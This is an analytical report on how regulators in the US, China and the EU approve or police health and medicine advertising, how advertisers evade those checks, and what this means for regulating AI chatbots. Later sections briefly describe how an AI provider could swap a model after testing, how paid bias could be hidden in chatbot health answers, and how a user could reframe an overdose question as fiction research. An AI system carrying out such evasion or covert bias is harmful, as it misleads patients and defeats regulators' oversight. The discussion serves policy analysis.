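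Larger totals combine different kinds of letters and recipients. King & Spalding counts more than 200 letters on drug promotion in 2025, but most went to online retailers, clinics and pharmacies. These included 58 warning letters on 9 September about copies of weight-loss and erectile dysfunction drugs. The administration spoke of about 100 "cease-and-desist" letters. The Coalition for Healthcare Communication, an industry group, later reported that the FDA had by then sent drug companies over 50 untitled letters, which are requests and have much less force than "cease-and-desist" suggests. The "thousands" of letters in some accounts were mostly general reminders to comply.

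Of the 74 letters to manufacturers, 42 concerned television. In many of them, the FDA objected to how an advertisement presented risks, for instance in small text or during dancing, quick scene changes and fast music. Since November 2024, companies have had to state the main risks in television and radio advertisements in a clear, conspicuous and neutral manner. A reviewer who compared a script with the approved label would have missed most of these faults, because they appear only in the finished advertisement.

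Two of the warning letters concerned an Oprah Winfrey special about weight-loss drugs. The FDA held the drug makers Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk responsible for what paid medical consultants said in it, although neither company had sponsored the programme. The law firm King & Spalding regards this as a sharp change of policy. Prior approval would probably not have caught the programme, because companies submit only what they regard as their own advertising.

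The FDA sent manufacturers five letters in the first eight months of the year and 69 in the last four, though the law had not changed. Chinese officials have to answer every application they accept, whereas American officials can largely choose how much to enforce, and that choice can change with the leadership. Robertson notes that the FDA sent most of its warning letters of early 2026 under a commissioner who has since left, and advises companies to watch for a shift in enforcement.

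In its April 2026 budget request, the FDA also asked Congress for firmer powers to treat a drug as misbranded if its advertising lacks fair balance or misleads people about effectiveness, according to an article on Notice & Comment. The law blog opposes the idea as a restriction on truthful advertising. The FDA's regulation already contains much the same standard, but moving it into the statute would make it harder for a company to argue that the agency had exceeded its powers.

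### The rule on risk information

The administration also wants to change what a television advertisement must contain. A printed drug advertisement must carry a "brief summary" of side effects, contraindications and effectiveness, which can run to several pages. A broadcast advertisement must state the major risks and either include the whole summary or make "adequate provision" for people to get the approved label elsewhere.

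This second option dates from 1969, but companies rarely used it until 1997, when the FDA explained that a website, a free telephone number, a printed advertisement and a reference to the viewer's doctor would satisfy it. Before then, reading out all the risks made most advertisements too long to be practical. Spending on consumer advertising of prescription drugs in all media rose from $1.1 billion in 1997 to $4.2 billion in 2005.

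The FDA plans to remove the option. *Coming Soon* (Levy and Wasserstein, 2026) reported in July that the government's agenda of planned rules listed the proposal for December 2026, with expected costs above $100 million a year. The FDA does not appear to have published it as of 5 December. Agencies often miss the agenda's dates, sometimes by years, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. Public comments and a final rule would still have to follow the proposal.

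Officials call adequate provision a loophole that lets companies withhold safety information. They say closing it "does not constitute a ban", according to Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026). Levy and Wasserstein expect it to work as a ban, because few companies could afford to broadcast several pages of risks. They also doubt that viewers would learn more, and point out that in 2015 the FDA advised print advertisers to focus on the most important risks instead of listing them all.

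The proposal's effect depends largely on how long the broadcast summary would have to be. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026), the FDA could require the same summary as in print or write a special version for broadcasting. If it required only a short list of the main risks, advertisements would get longer but could still run. If it required the full text, it could end most television drug advertising without approving or refusing any advertisement, because section 352 limits only its power to require prior approval.

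In July 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to ban direct-to-consumer advertising of prescription drugs outright, arguing that neither new rules nor tougher enforcement could adequately deal with the harm (*Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*, in the group's own newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills).

### The request for review in advance

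On 31 March 2026, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Roger Marshall, a Republican, urged the FDA to use its existing power to require companies to submit certain drug advertisements before they air, particularly those for high-risk drugs and drugs with the greatest effect on public health. They had made a similar request about weight-loss drugs, according to JD Supra's *FDA pushes for broader powers to curb misleading direct-to-consumer drug advertising*. They argue that some companies treat a letter after the broadcast as a normal consequence of doing business.

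The FDA could use section 353c to review television drug advertisements before they air, without needing a new law, though it still could not order most changes. The workload might be manageable, since reviewers handled every broadcast item in 2005, when there were fewer than 500. But Snow and Levy expect delays if the agency lacks staff.

Snow and Levy also point out that the result would depend on when the FDA reviewed an advertisement. A storyboard is cheap to change, but it doesn't show pace, music or the size of the text. A finished film shows these things, but the company has already paid for it and might have to shoot it again. In 2024 the agency objected to a finished migraine advertisement whose storyboard it had already reviewed. Snow and Levy think the added cost and time could reduce the number of television drug advertisements as well as the number of misleading ones.

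## How does the European Union divide approval between member states and a list of permitted claims?

The European Union has no office that reviews medical advertisements. EU law sets rules on the content of medicine advertisements and lets each member state decide whether officials check them before or after publication. For foods and supplements, the European Commission keeps a list of permitted health claims that applies in every member state. The maker of an antifungal cream may need approval for an advertisement in Paris but not in Berlin, while a seller of calcium tablets can print the same permitted claim about bones in both cities without seeking approval.

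The EU bans advertising prescription medicines to the public, so the choice between checking advertisements before or after publication mainly affects non-prescription medicines and material for health professionals. The EU's own rules on medicine advertising seem to require advance approval only for vaccination campaigns, which are exempt from the ban if approved.

### What every member state must provide

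Article 97 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires member states to have "adequate and effective methods" of monitoring medicine advertising, which "may be based on a system of prior vetting". A state that decides against prior approval must still let people and organisations with a legitimate interest, as national law defines it, take an advertisement to court or to an authority that can act on complaints. The court or authority must be able to stop a misleading advertisement under a fast procedure, and the complainant doesn't have to prove that it caused any loss or that the company meant to mislead.

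The same bodies must also be able to forbid a misleading advertisement that a company is about to publish. This power resembles prior approval, but it works only if someone learns of the advertisement in time and objects.

States may also let a court order the company to publish the ruling or a corrective statement. Industry bodies may police advertising too, as long as complainants can still go to a court or authority. France needs these powers as much as Germany does, because a company can ignore the approval procedure or change the text after approval.

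### France

Suppose the maker of the antifungal cream wants to show its fifteen-second video on French television. It first has to get a visa from the national medicines agency, ANSM, which has different procedures for advertising to the public and to health professionals. According to ANSM's *Control over medicine advertising*, the agency judges each application by three main criteria:

- The advertisement must comply with the medicine's marketing authorisation and with the treatment strategies that the French National Health Authority (HAS) recommends.
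- It must present the medicine objectively and promote its proper use.
- It must not mislead or undermine the protection of public health.

France checks advertisements against HAS recommendations as well as the approved label, which is the main reference in China. Suppose a drug's label covers all adults with high blood pressure, but HAS recommends the drug only after cheaper ones have failed. A leaflet that presented it as the first choice would agree with the label but could still be refused a visa. This makes the reviewer's job harder, because treatment recommendations change more often than labels and leave more room for interpretation.

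The French public sees advertising for only some non-prescription medicines. EU law lets member states ban public advertising of medicines that the health system may reimburse, and France does so, with exceptions such as vaccines and products that help people stop smoking. The cream could be advertised on television only if French health insurance did not cover it.

The procedure is also slower than China's. Companies apply during filing periods that ANSM sets for the year, and the agency then has about two months to decide, compared with ten working days in China. A French company that misses a filing period has to wait for the next one, which makes it hard to advertise in response to news, such as an early hay fever season.

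### Why France extended approval to doctors' material

France has required prior approval of advertising to health professionals since 2012. Before then, a company published its material and sent the agency a copy within eight days, much as an American company files Form 2253. The change followed the scandal over Mediator, a drug that the French company Servier sold from 1976. Its approved uses included treating overweight people with diabetes, but many doctors prescribed it as a slimming aid. The drug damaged patients' heart valves, and estimates of the deaths it caused range from several hundred to about 2,000. France withdrew it in 2009, and in December 2011 parliament passed a drug safety law that included the new advertising rule.

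Prior approval could have dealt with only part of what went wrong with Mediator. A reviewer would have refused a leaflet that recommended the drug for slimming, because the label did not cover that use. But the reviewer could not have discovered the heart damage by checking a leaflet against the label, because the label gave doctors no proper warning of it. Approving a leaflet also does not control what a sales representative says to a doctor while handing it over.

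Another French rule helps when the label itself is in doubt. While the authorities are reassessing whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks, the company may not advertise it, even with material that ANSM has already approved. The rule applies only once a reassessment has begun, and in the case of Mediator the authorities were slow to act on the warnings they had.

### Italy and Germany

Italy also requires approval, but has different rules for advertising to the public and to professionals. Its medicines code of 2006 requires the health ministry to authorise most advertising to the public. If the ministry does not respond within 45 days, the company may treat the application as granted. The advertisement then carries the date of the authorisation, which serves a similar purpose to the Chinese approval number. For material aimed at doctors, the company sends a copy to the medicines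 agency and may start using it ten days later unless the agency objects.

In one country, advertisements to the public need approval, while material for doctors needs only notification and a short waiting period. This makes some sense because doctors can judge a claim better than patients can. But only doctors can prescribe, so misleading them can affect every patient they treat. After the Mediator scandal, French lawmakers gave more weight to that risk.

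In Germany, the maker of the cream can broadcast its video without first submitting it for approval. A statute on the advertising of medicines sets the content rules and state authorities supervise compliance, but competitors and trade associations do much of the enforcement. A rival that thinks the video's claims are exaggerated usually writes to the company first and demands that it promise to stop, with a penalty for breaking the promise. If the company refuses, the rival can ask a court for an injunction, which the court may grant quickly, before a full trial.

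This system costs the state little. Rivals know the products well and have a commercial reason to watch each other, whereas officials must choose which of thousands of advertisements to check. However, companies have little reason to challenge an exaggeration that they all use. If every maker of cough syrup implies that its product shortens a cold, a lawsuit against one would threaten the others' advertising too. A consumer group could still sue, but it would need the money and the expertise. Compliance studies would be needed to tell whether German companies comply as well as French ones, because the legal texts cannot show this.

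| | Advertising to the public | Material for health professionals |
|---|---|---|
| France | Approval by the medicines agency | Approval by the medicines agency |
| Italy | Approval by the health ministry, automatic after 45 days | Notification, with a ten-day wait |
| Germany | Review after publication | Review after publication |

### One decision for every seller

The list of permitted health claims for foods and supplements is based on Regulation 1924/2006, which the EU adopted in December 2006. The regulation bans unlisted claims made in pictures and symbols as well as in words. A seller of calcium tablets may write that calcium is needed for normal bones, but a drawing of a crumbling spine becoming whole again could count as a separate, unauthorised claim.

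To add a claim to the list, someone submits the proposed wording with evidence. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the EU's scientific adviser on food, assesses whether the evidence shows that the food has the claimed effect. The Commission then decides, together with the member states, whether to authorise the claim and under what conditions. National authorities and courts check after publication whether a product meets the conditions and whether the seller has stayed within the claim.

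The regulation that contains the list lets sellers use other wording with the same meaning, partly because a sentence that is clear to scientists may confuse shoppers. "Calcium helps keep your bones normal" would probably pass, while "calcium prevents fractures" would not. This rule avoids refusals like one in Shanghai, where an official rejected a pregnancy test advertisement over a harmless paraphrase. But companies bear the risk that a court will later decide their paraphrase went too far.

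Letting every seller use a claim also weakens the incentive to prove a new one, because competitors can use the result for free after one company pays for the trials. The regulation therefore lets an applicant keep a claim to itself for five years if the claim depends on the applicant's own unpublished data. The first company to get this protection sold a tomato extract, with a claim about keeping blood platelets from clumping. Calcium sellers didn't need the protection because the evidence for their claims had been public for decades.

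### From 44,000 submissions to 222 claims

The list began with a collection exercise. Member states gathered the claims that companies were already using about the ordinary functions of the body, and sent them to Brussels. The Commission merged duplicates and passed the result to EFSA, which finished most of the work in mid-2011. The numbers shrank at each stage:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Claims from member states | about 44,000 |
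| Entries after the Commission merged duplicates | 4,637 |
| Entries that EFSA assessed | 2,758 |
| Entries on hold, nearly all about plants | 1,548 |
| Entries that applicants withdrew | 331 |
| Claims on the first list, May 2012 | 222 |

Roughly one in five of the entries that EFSA assessed passed. The 222 listed claims correspond to nearly 500 of those entries, because many entries made the same point in different words, so counting each listed claim only once would understate the pass rate at 8%. Most of the rejected entries failed because the evidence did not show the effect, sometimes because the applicant had not identified the ingredient precisely. A claim that failed was not necessarily false, but most of the claims on European food packets had rested on evidence too weak to convince EFSA's scientists.

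The Commission was due to adopt the list by January 2010 but was more than two years late. Each decision was slow, but a European seller of calcium tablets can now rewrite its advertisements every day without a reviewer having to check them, whereas officials in Shanghai must review nearly every change.

Scientific evidence is not always enough to get a claim onto the list. EFSA accepted several claims that glucose contributes to normal energy metabolism, but in 2015 the Commission refused to authorise them. It argued that the claims would encourage people to eat more sugar, contrary to accepted dietary advice. The applicant, which makes Dextro Energy glucose tablets, challenged the refusal in the EU courts and lost. A positive list therefore gives whoever controls it some power to keep true statements out of advertising. That power is easier to defend for a claim that promotes sugar than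 for one that would help someone choose a treatment.

### The plant claims that nobody decided

The entries on hold concern botanicals, which are plant substances such as ginger, ginseng and valerian. According to Food Compliance International's *The CJEU clarifies use of health claims on botanicals* (2025), the Commission suspended their evaluation in 2010, mainly because there were no trials in humans. The company puts the backlog at more than 2,000 applications, compared with EFSA's figure of 1,548 at the time of the assessments. In 2012 the Commission created a formal list of claims on hold.

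The lack of trials would normally have led to refusals. But EU medicines law allows a company to register a traditional herbal medicine based on at least 30 years of use, without trials showing that it works. If EFSA had applied its usual standard, companies could have relied on tradition to claim that valerian tablets help with sleep when selling them as medicines, but not when selling them as supplements. Supplement makers thought this unfair. Accepting tradition as evidence for foods would have put sellers of vitamins and minerals at a disadvantage, because they had been required to produce better evidence. The Commission did not choose either standard, and the claims were still undecided 15 years later.

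In the meantime, sellers had to rely on transitional rules, which differ by type of claim. A company may use a claim on the waiting list about bodily functions, such as digestion, on its own responsibility if the claim also complies with national law. The rules for claims about psychological functions are stricter. If a member state had not evaluated and authorised such a claim before the regulation took effect, someone had to apply to the national authority before 19 January 2008.

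### The ruling of April 2025

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered these rules in a case about a supplement containing saffron and melon juice extracts. Its German seller, Novel Nutriology, advertised that the extracts improved mood and reduced feelings of stress and fatigue, according to the CJEU press release *Advertising using health claims relating to botanical substances is currently prohibited* (2025). A German trade association sued, which is how much of German advertising law is enforced. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the CJEU whether the ban on unauthorised claims applied while the Commission had suspended its evaluation.

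The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (2025) of 30 April, in case C-386/23, held that a seller may not use a health claim about a botanical until the Commission has examined the claim and put it on the list, unless a transitional rule already permits it. No transitional rule covered Novel Nutriology's claims. According to the Court's summary, reprinted by ZWP online, the claims concerned psychological functions, Germany had not authorised them before the regulation, and the company had not applied by the 2008 deadline.

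Parziale (2025), a legal scholar at the Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies in Pisa, reads the judgment as confirming that the prohibition holds even when the administration delays. A good argument for this result is that if a long delay lifted the ban, companies with the weakest evidence would gain most, since they would be free to advertise because nobody had been able to assess their claims. Consumers also can't tell whether a claim on a packet has passed an assessment or is still waiting for one.

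The argument against the transitional rules is that a company cannot end the delay. A seller with a new claim about saffron and mood is too late for the 2008 deadline and, however good its evidence, cannot expect an ordinary decision from the Commission while the evaluation of botanicals is suspended. Meanwhile, the seller of a ginger capsule can keep advertising a pending claim about digestion that EFSA has never assessed. The rules thus favour claims that were already in use when the regulation arrived, largely regardless of whether they are true. They have also left national authorities uncertain about what to enforce, and some of the resulting disputes have gone to court.

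The effect of prior approval depends heavily on what happens when a reviewer does not answer. In Italy, silence from the ministry eventually counts as approval. An American company with a drug on accelerated approval can publish an advertisement after 30 days if the FDA has not replied. For a new botanical claim in the EU, silence counts as refusal and can last indefinitely. Refusal by default protects the public from untested claims, but it puts no pressure on the regulator to decide. A deadline that turned silence into approval would create that pressure, but it would also let claims through whenever the regulator was short of staff.

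### The new medicines directive

The EU has adopted a new medicines directive that repeals its 2001 code, as InfoEUROPA's *Directiva código de la Unión sobre medicamentos de uso humano* (2026) notes. EPTRI reports that the European Parliament gave its final approval on 25 November 2026 and that Directive 2026/2649 appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December. National approval systems can continue under the old rules until most of the new ones apply in December 2028.

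They can probably continue afterwards. The Council of the EU's February 2026 compromise text repeats the wording of Article 97 almost exactly, including the phrase about prior vetting, and renumbers it as Article 186. Under that text, France could keep its visas and Germany could keep relying on lawsuits.

The compromise text keeps the ban on advertising prescription medicines to the public, with an exception for vaccination campaigns. The old directive exempts campaigns that industry carries out *and* national authorities approve, but the compromise appears to replace "and" with "or". If the final directive has the same wording, a manufacturer could run a vaccination campaign without approval unless national law required it. This would remove the only compulsory approval in the EU's advertising rules for medicines.

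Most of the other changes concern what an advertisement may contain. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes them in *EU Pharma Package* (2026) as a refinement of the existing rules and expects several to affect companies significantly.

A stricter rule on comparisons would let a company say that its medicine is safer or more effective than another only if the approved labels of both products support the claim. Crowell & Moring points out that a company could no longer cite a trial that the labels do not mention, even if the trial was sound and did not contradict them. Labels rarely compare one medicine with another, so most claims of superiority would probably disappear. The rule would simplify review, because reviewers would only need to check the two labels. But it could keep doctors from learning through advertising that a new trial has found one drug better than its rival.

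Another change extends the definition of advertising to promotion that names no particular medicine, such as a pharmacy's campaign for its whole range. Member states may ban this kind of advertising altogether. Like the American rules, the EU text excludes information about a disease, but only if it contains no reference to medicines, "even indirect". It keeps the exemption for correspondence that answers a specific question about a medicine, but adds the condition that the answer must not promote the medicine's use.

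The text also covers recommendations by influencers. The old directive already banned advertisements in which scientists, health professionals or celebrities recommend a medicine to the public. The new wording adds health care facilities and refers to direct and indirect recommendations. States could also suspend the advertising of a medicine during a shortage, including accurate advertisements they had already approved, because more demand would leave some patients without the drug.

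Companies in every member state must also keep a sample of each advertisement, with a note of its audience, how it was distributed and when it first appeared, and either send these to the authorities or keep them available. The German maker of the antifungal cream can broadcast its video without prior approval, but must be able to show officials the video and its first broadcast date on request.

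## How do advertisers avoid or defeat prior approval?

Prior approval relies on a fixed text, an identified applicant, a reliable reference document and someone who compares the published advertisement with the approved one. Advertisers have found ways around all of these. Some deceive the reviewer, some publish something different after approval, and others never apply. Most of the evidence comes from cases that regulators chose to publicise, so it is a better guide to how evasion works than to how common it is. Chinese market regulators dealt with 20,302 illegal advertising cases in the first half of 2026, but that total covers every kind of product, and there is no separate count of advertisements that lacked approval.

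### Deceiving the reviewer

Anhui Zhenghutang, a company in eastern China, altered the product instructions it submitted with some of its applications to advertise simple medical devices such as cooling gels and pressure patches. The uses and directions differed from those on file with the authorities, and officials approved the advertisements based on the false text. According to CCTV's *十起民生领域违法广告典型案例公布* (2026), a report on ten cases that SAMR publicised, the local regulator fined the company 138,000 yuan in January 2026. The provincial regulator cancelled 839 of its approval numbers and barred it from applying for three years. The fine was about 164 yuan per cancelled approval, so the cancellations and the ban probably hurt the company far more.

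A reviewer could prevent this fraud by taking the instructions from the official file instead of from the applicant. That would be harder with an AI system, because the developer usually holds most of the test results and there may be no independent file to compare them with.

A reviewer with the right documents can also be too lenient. China classed Hongmao Medicinal Liquor, a blend of 67 ingredients from Inner Mongolia, as a non-prescription medicine in 2003. Its maker widely promoted it as a cure-all, according to Caixin's *Medicinal Liquor Scandal Draws Government Investigation* (2018). The product became a national scandal in April 2018, after the arrest of a doctor who had criticised it. According to a commentary in China Daily, the company had committed 2,630 advertising violations, although local drug authorities had always approved its advertisements.

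The company blamed distributors and retailers for the violations. If it was right, the public often saw advertisements that officials had not approved. Li Enze, a Beijing lawyer, told China Daily that authorities in Inner Mongolia were lax in their scrutiny because they wanted to protect a local business. Both explanations could be true. CGTN's *Chinese drug authority urges medicinal liquor brand to answer public concerns* reported that the national regulator eventually asked the company to explain five years of penalties for false advertising, and disclosed 137 recorded adverse reactions between 2004 and 2017.

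China still sends each application to the manufacturer's home province, so the officials who decide may have a local interest in the result. AI developers would have a similar advantage if each country or state approved the systems of its own companies and the others accepted its decisions.

### Publishing something different

AbbVie's television spot for Ubrelvy, a migraine tablet, shows how much an advertisement's meaning can change between the plan and the finished film. In the thirty seconds, the tennis player Serena Williams first holds her head in a talk-show dressing room. She then walks down a hallway looking relaxed while her voice says that one dose "works fast to eliminate migraine pain", and moments later she waves to a studio audience.

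FDA (2024) objected that the film made the drug seem faster and more reliable than it is. In the trials, 19% to 22% of patients were free of pain two hours after a dose, compared with 12% to 14% on a placebo. The storyboard, a frame-by-frame plan of the film, set the opening in the afternoon and a later scene in the evening, but nothing in the film indicated that hours had passed. Small text said that some people were free of pain within two hours, but the FDA judged that this did not correct the impression.

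Snow and Levy cite the case as a sign that review before broadcast can miss misleading advertisements, but the letter only partly supports this. AbbVie sent the storyboard together with the finished film on Form 2253, which companies file at first use, so the letter doesn't show that officials had cleared the storyboard in advance. However, Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2024) notes that the FDA had earlier advised AbbVie on similar claims and presentations. Parts of the published letter are redacted, so outsiders cannot tell whether AbbVie ignored the advice or thought it had followed it.

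The FDA also sent its letter late, on 29 August. AbbVie said it had stopped airing the advertisement after the first half of 2024, according to pharmaphorum's *AbbVie faulted for misleading ad featuring Serena Williams*. The agency later accepted that the company had addressed the violations, and AbbVie seems to have lost little beyond the use of an advertisement it had already retired.

China closes this gap on paper by requiring the applicant to submit an exact sample and forbidding changes to it. An AI provider could reopen the gap by replacing the model after a regulator had tested it, or by editing the standing instructions added to every conversation. A user could reopen it for a single answer by cropping the sentence about seeing a doctor out of a screenshot.

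### Turning promotion into education

Approval applies only to advertisements, so a promoter can escape it by publishing something that officials do not recognise as one. In China the disguise is often a health talk or a patient's story. On 13 August 2025 SAMR and two health authorities issued guidelines on how to recognise advertisements for hospitals and clinics. As CMS's *China's SAMR Clarifies Rules for Identifying Disguised Medical Advertisement* explains, officials should consider the content, purpose, channel and form of a publication. Health education counts as disguised advertising if, for example, it:

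- promotes a particular hospital by claiming better techniques, equipment or results;
- uses case studies or patient testimonials to promote a hospital or its services;
- links to a hospital or service related to the topic, or to a shop selling the drugs or devices needed for the treatment.

The guidelines also allow ordinary communication. Hospitals may recruit patients for trials, direct people to the right department and hold online consultations without this counting as advertising. They may publish their fees, staff and services on their own websites, and on shopping platforms in a table-like format that leaves little room for persuasion. Doctors may give their name, title and hospital in educational videos.

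CMS notes that the guidelines should not, in theory, be the basis for penalties, but expects officials to rely on them anyway. According to LexisNexis' *Three Authorities Issue Guidelines for the Identification of Medical Advertisements* (2025), the guidelines also provide for market regulators, which police advertising, and health authorities, which supervise doctors, to pass leads to each other.

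A case from August 2026 shows that the guidelines had not stopped disguised drug promotion. A user of the social network Weibo pointed out that doctors with very large followings were recommending the same prescription drug in different words. The National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine (2026) investigated and found the report largely true. It found that 27 doctors at 22 institutions had used the guise of health education to recommend a granule whose name describes it as removing toxins and clearing fat. The administration had the videos removed and told the institutions to check their staff's online accounts.

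A year earlier, the authorities had tightened checks on the medical credentials of people who publish health information online and had banned them from advertising medical products, as China Daily's *China steps up supervision over online health science popularization* (2025) reported. Credential checks would not have stopped these doctors, because their credentials were real. Each video could also have passed for a doctor's honest opinion, and the promotion became much easier to see when someone compared several.

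In the United States and the EU, companies can legally avoid the advertising rules by running disease-awareness campaigns that do not refer to a drug. If doctors have only one new eczema treatment to prescribe, a campaign about eczema may increase its sales almost as much as an advertisement that names it.

A drug company could use the same method with a chatbot by paying the provider to mention a condition or a treatment slightly more often in health answers. Any one answer would look like neutral information, so a regulator would have to compare thousands of them to find the bias.

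### Selling a medicine as something else

In China, advertisements for ordinary foods and household goods need no approval, so a seller can call a product ordinary, skip the review and make medical claims. These claims are illegal, but the authorities can act only after publication.

CCTV's report describes a company in Xuzhou that used a livestream presenter to sell glucosamine and probiotic capsules, both ordinary foods. The company advertised them as improving joints and killing *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes stomach ulcers. The regulator took 629,100 yuan from the company and 109,900 yuan from the presenter in fines and confiscated income. Another company sold a neck and shoulder patch as an ordinary product and claimed that it treated slipped discs.

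Online shops using the name "Hong Kong Pharmacy" did this on a larger scale. They sold plasters and pills with medicinal-sounding names and promised pain relief, but officials found that products such as the plasters were everyday goods. According to the National Administration of Traditional Chinese Medicine, the main shopping and video platforms removed 35 shops, 3,318 product listings and 342 advertisements, and blocked another 460 items before they appeared.

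The method works because the seller, not the regulator, first decides what category a product belongs to. It also puts honest companies at a disadvantage. The maker of the registered antifungal cream must stay within its label and wait for a decision, while a rival can sell an unregistered cream as a cosmetic and immediately promise a cure. In April 2026, SAMR issued a notice opening a six-month campaign against false online promotion of foods and health foods. Its first listed target was ordinary foods promoted with stated or implied medical benefits.

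In the United States, a claim to treat a disease makes a supplement a drug, so relabelling a product as a supplement gives the seller no legal advantage, but enforcement still depends on someone finding the claim.

An AI provider could call its product a wellness companion and still let it answer questions about drug doses. Users could also change the category, for instance by saying a question about an overdose is research for a novel. A rule that relied on the provider's description would miss both, so a regulator would have to examine the system's answers.

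### Sellers outside the approval system

Some sellers offer a real medicine that has no approved label. US pharmacies may mix drugs themselves, a practice called compounding, to cover shortages or meet a patient's special needs. The FDA does not review these products for safety, effectiveness or quality before sale. Telehealth companies, which arrange prescriptions online, have marketed compounded versions of semaglutide and tirzepatide, the active ingredients in the best-selling weight-loss injections.

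On 3 March 2026 the FDA sent 30 warning letters to telehealth companies. PharmTech's *Why the FDA Issued 30 Warning Letters to Telehealth Sites* (2026) describes two main violations. Some companies implied that their compounded drugs were the same as the approved ones. Others put their own brand on the product without making clear that another business had made it. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said that compounders should not work in a way that "circumvents FDA's approval process".

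Without an approved label, a reviewer has no text to check the claims against, and selling another company's product under a new brand hides who is responsible for its quality. Only companies with approved drugs must file Form 2253, so the FDA does not receive these advertisements that way. The March letters were the second large wave in six months, which suggests that the September 2025 letters had not ended the practice, though some recipients may have been different. Requiring Eli Lilly or Novo Nordisk, which sell the approved injections, to submit every advertisement in advance would do nothing about these sellers.

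AI services have close equivalents. A clinic can put its own name on a chatbot that runs on another company's model, and patients may not know whose system is advising them. Some developers also publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. When someone runs one on a home computer, there is no provider that a regulator could require to apply for approval.

### Livestreams, private rooms and influencers

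A livestream presenter who answers viewers' questions has no finished script to submit. An official could approve the opening pitch for an antifungal cream in advance, but not the reply to a viewer who asks whether it also works on eczema.

Chinese officials found that some sellers also use private livestream rooms to avoid supervision. *专项整治私域直播*, an article by the Chinese news site 环球网, describes how sellers attract customers with free health lectures and gifts and then move them into these rooms. In a SAMR campaign against false promotion of medicines and health products to older people, officials collected 9,268 leads, handled 6,175 cases and imposed 103.5 million yuan in fines and confiscations, though these totals include much besides livestreams.

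Authorities in Guangdong punished Weizan, a platform that hosted private livestreams, for helping sellers promote products falsely. Weizan had supplied the technology but had not made the claims itself. Punishing the platform makes sense if the livestreams are hidden from inspectors, because the platform is much easier to find than each seller.

Ordinary social media accounts present a milder version of the problem. A company in Xi'an illegally advertised a prescription capsule on its WeChat account and paid a 129,000 yuan fine. In *数字时代背景下处方药广告的监管困境与应对策略*, an article on regulating prescription drug advertising, Fu and Wang (2026) count targeted distribution among the new trends. An advertisement that reaches only people likely to want the drug will probably draw fewer complaints than a poster in the street.

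American officials have similar worries. When the FDA announced its crackdown in September 2025, it accused influencers as well as drug companies of misleading patients (Gaffney, 2025, *In a major shift, FDA unveils 'crackdown' on DTC drug advertising*). An influencer's remarks in an interview, like those of the paid consultants in the Oprah Winfrey special, may never pass through the company department that files advertisements.

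Chatbot conversations are as improvised as livestreams and more private than invitation-only rooms, so they would escape prior approval without any effort by the provider. But a provider can record everything its system produces, and an inspector with access to those records could learn more than one who arrives after a livestream has ended. That access would considerably reduce users' privacy.

### Publishers that do not check

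China relies on publishers to refuse advertisements that lack approval, but some do not check for it. In June 2020 the authorities fined Baidu Video, an online video service, three times the fee it had earned from an unapproved medical advertisement. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *Advertising For Pharmaceutical And Health Care Products And Services In China* (2020) reports that many other platforms have received similar penalties, and that publishers and advertisers often ignore the approval requirement. Medical and health products made up more than half of the illegal advertising cases that SAMR publicised in 2019. Missing approval was one of the main faults, along with exaggerated effects and omitted side effects.

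The size of the fine may help to explain this. If a publisher earns 10,000 yuan from an unapproved advertisement and the regulator catches it, the publisher loses that fee and pays a fine of up to 30,000 yuan, a total of up to 40,000. On average, the publisher still profits if the regulator catches fewer than one in four such advertisements. This calculation excludes the risk of losing a business licence in serious cases, which probably matters more to a large platform than to a small one.

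Many sellers now publish their own advertisements, so no separate publisher checks them. A pharmacy company in Shandong put unreviewed device advertisements on its own product pages, with promises to repair gums in three days and firm up loose teeth in seven. It paid a fine of 300,000 yuan. A company in Haikou used its WeChat account to run an unreviewed advertisement in which a customer claimed that an aloe drink had cured several chronic illnesses. It paid a fine of 150,000 yuan.

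Television stations have staff to check advertisements but have still broadcast false ones for years. In 2017 China's broadcasting regulator took 40 advertisements off the air, including one for a cough remedy. According to the National Radio and Television Administration's *Notice on Strengthening the Administration of Internet Audio-visual Programs Involving Pharmaceutical Advertising* (2017), the main problems were that advertisements were disguised as programmes or ran as teleshopping films, exaggerated their claims, and used doctors, experts and patients.

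The regulator began another campaign in August 2025. By its own assessment, it had removed all medical advertisements with false claims from national television channels by the end of March 2026 (Reuters, 2026). He Biao, the regulator's deputy head, repeated this at a press conference on 17 September and said that monitoring would continue so that the problem did not return (China News Service, 2026). The reports do not give the number of advertisements involved.

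Neither Reuters nor China News Service reported whether those advertisements had approval numbers, and the regulator does not appear to have published any figures. If the advertisements had no numbers, the stations failed to make the simplest check. If the numbers were genuine, either the stations broadcast something other than the approved version or officials had approved false claims. The 2017 advertisements were probably unapproved or altered, because Chinese rules forbid doctors and patients to recommend a medicine in advertisements, and a reviewer should have noticed such recommendations at once.

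A chatbot provider is more like the Shandong pharmacy than a television station, since it both produces and publishes the text. App stores and websites that embed chatbots could act as an outside check, but like Baidu Video, they earn money from what they carry, which would give them a reason not to examine it closely.

### Fake doctors on demand

Advertisers used fake experts before generative AI existed. In one of SAMR's 2026 cases, a company advertised the weight-loss drug orlistat without review and invented a medical student, a laboratory scene and results from taking the drug. CCTV did not mention AI in its account of the case. With generative tools, a seller can create a fake expert in minutes without an actor.

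OECD's *AI-Generated Fake TV Host Used in Deceptive Health Product Ads in Beijing* (2025) describes an October 2025 case in which advertisements for health products used an AI-generated imitation of a television host. In South Korea, a distributor used an AI-generated doctor to sell ordinary food as an anti-ageing treatment, and made 8.1 billion won in sales before the authorities stepped in, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Doctor Used in Fraudulent Anti-Aging Product Ads in South Korea* (2026). A month later, Korean officials found 26 companies that had used AI-generated people and images to promote diet products and had sold more than 60,000 of them (OECD's *AI-Generated Images Used in Deceptive Diet Product Advertising in South Korea* (2026)). All three entries come from the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which uses AI to summarise news reports, so they are better for the outline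 of a case than for details.

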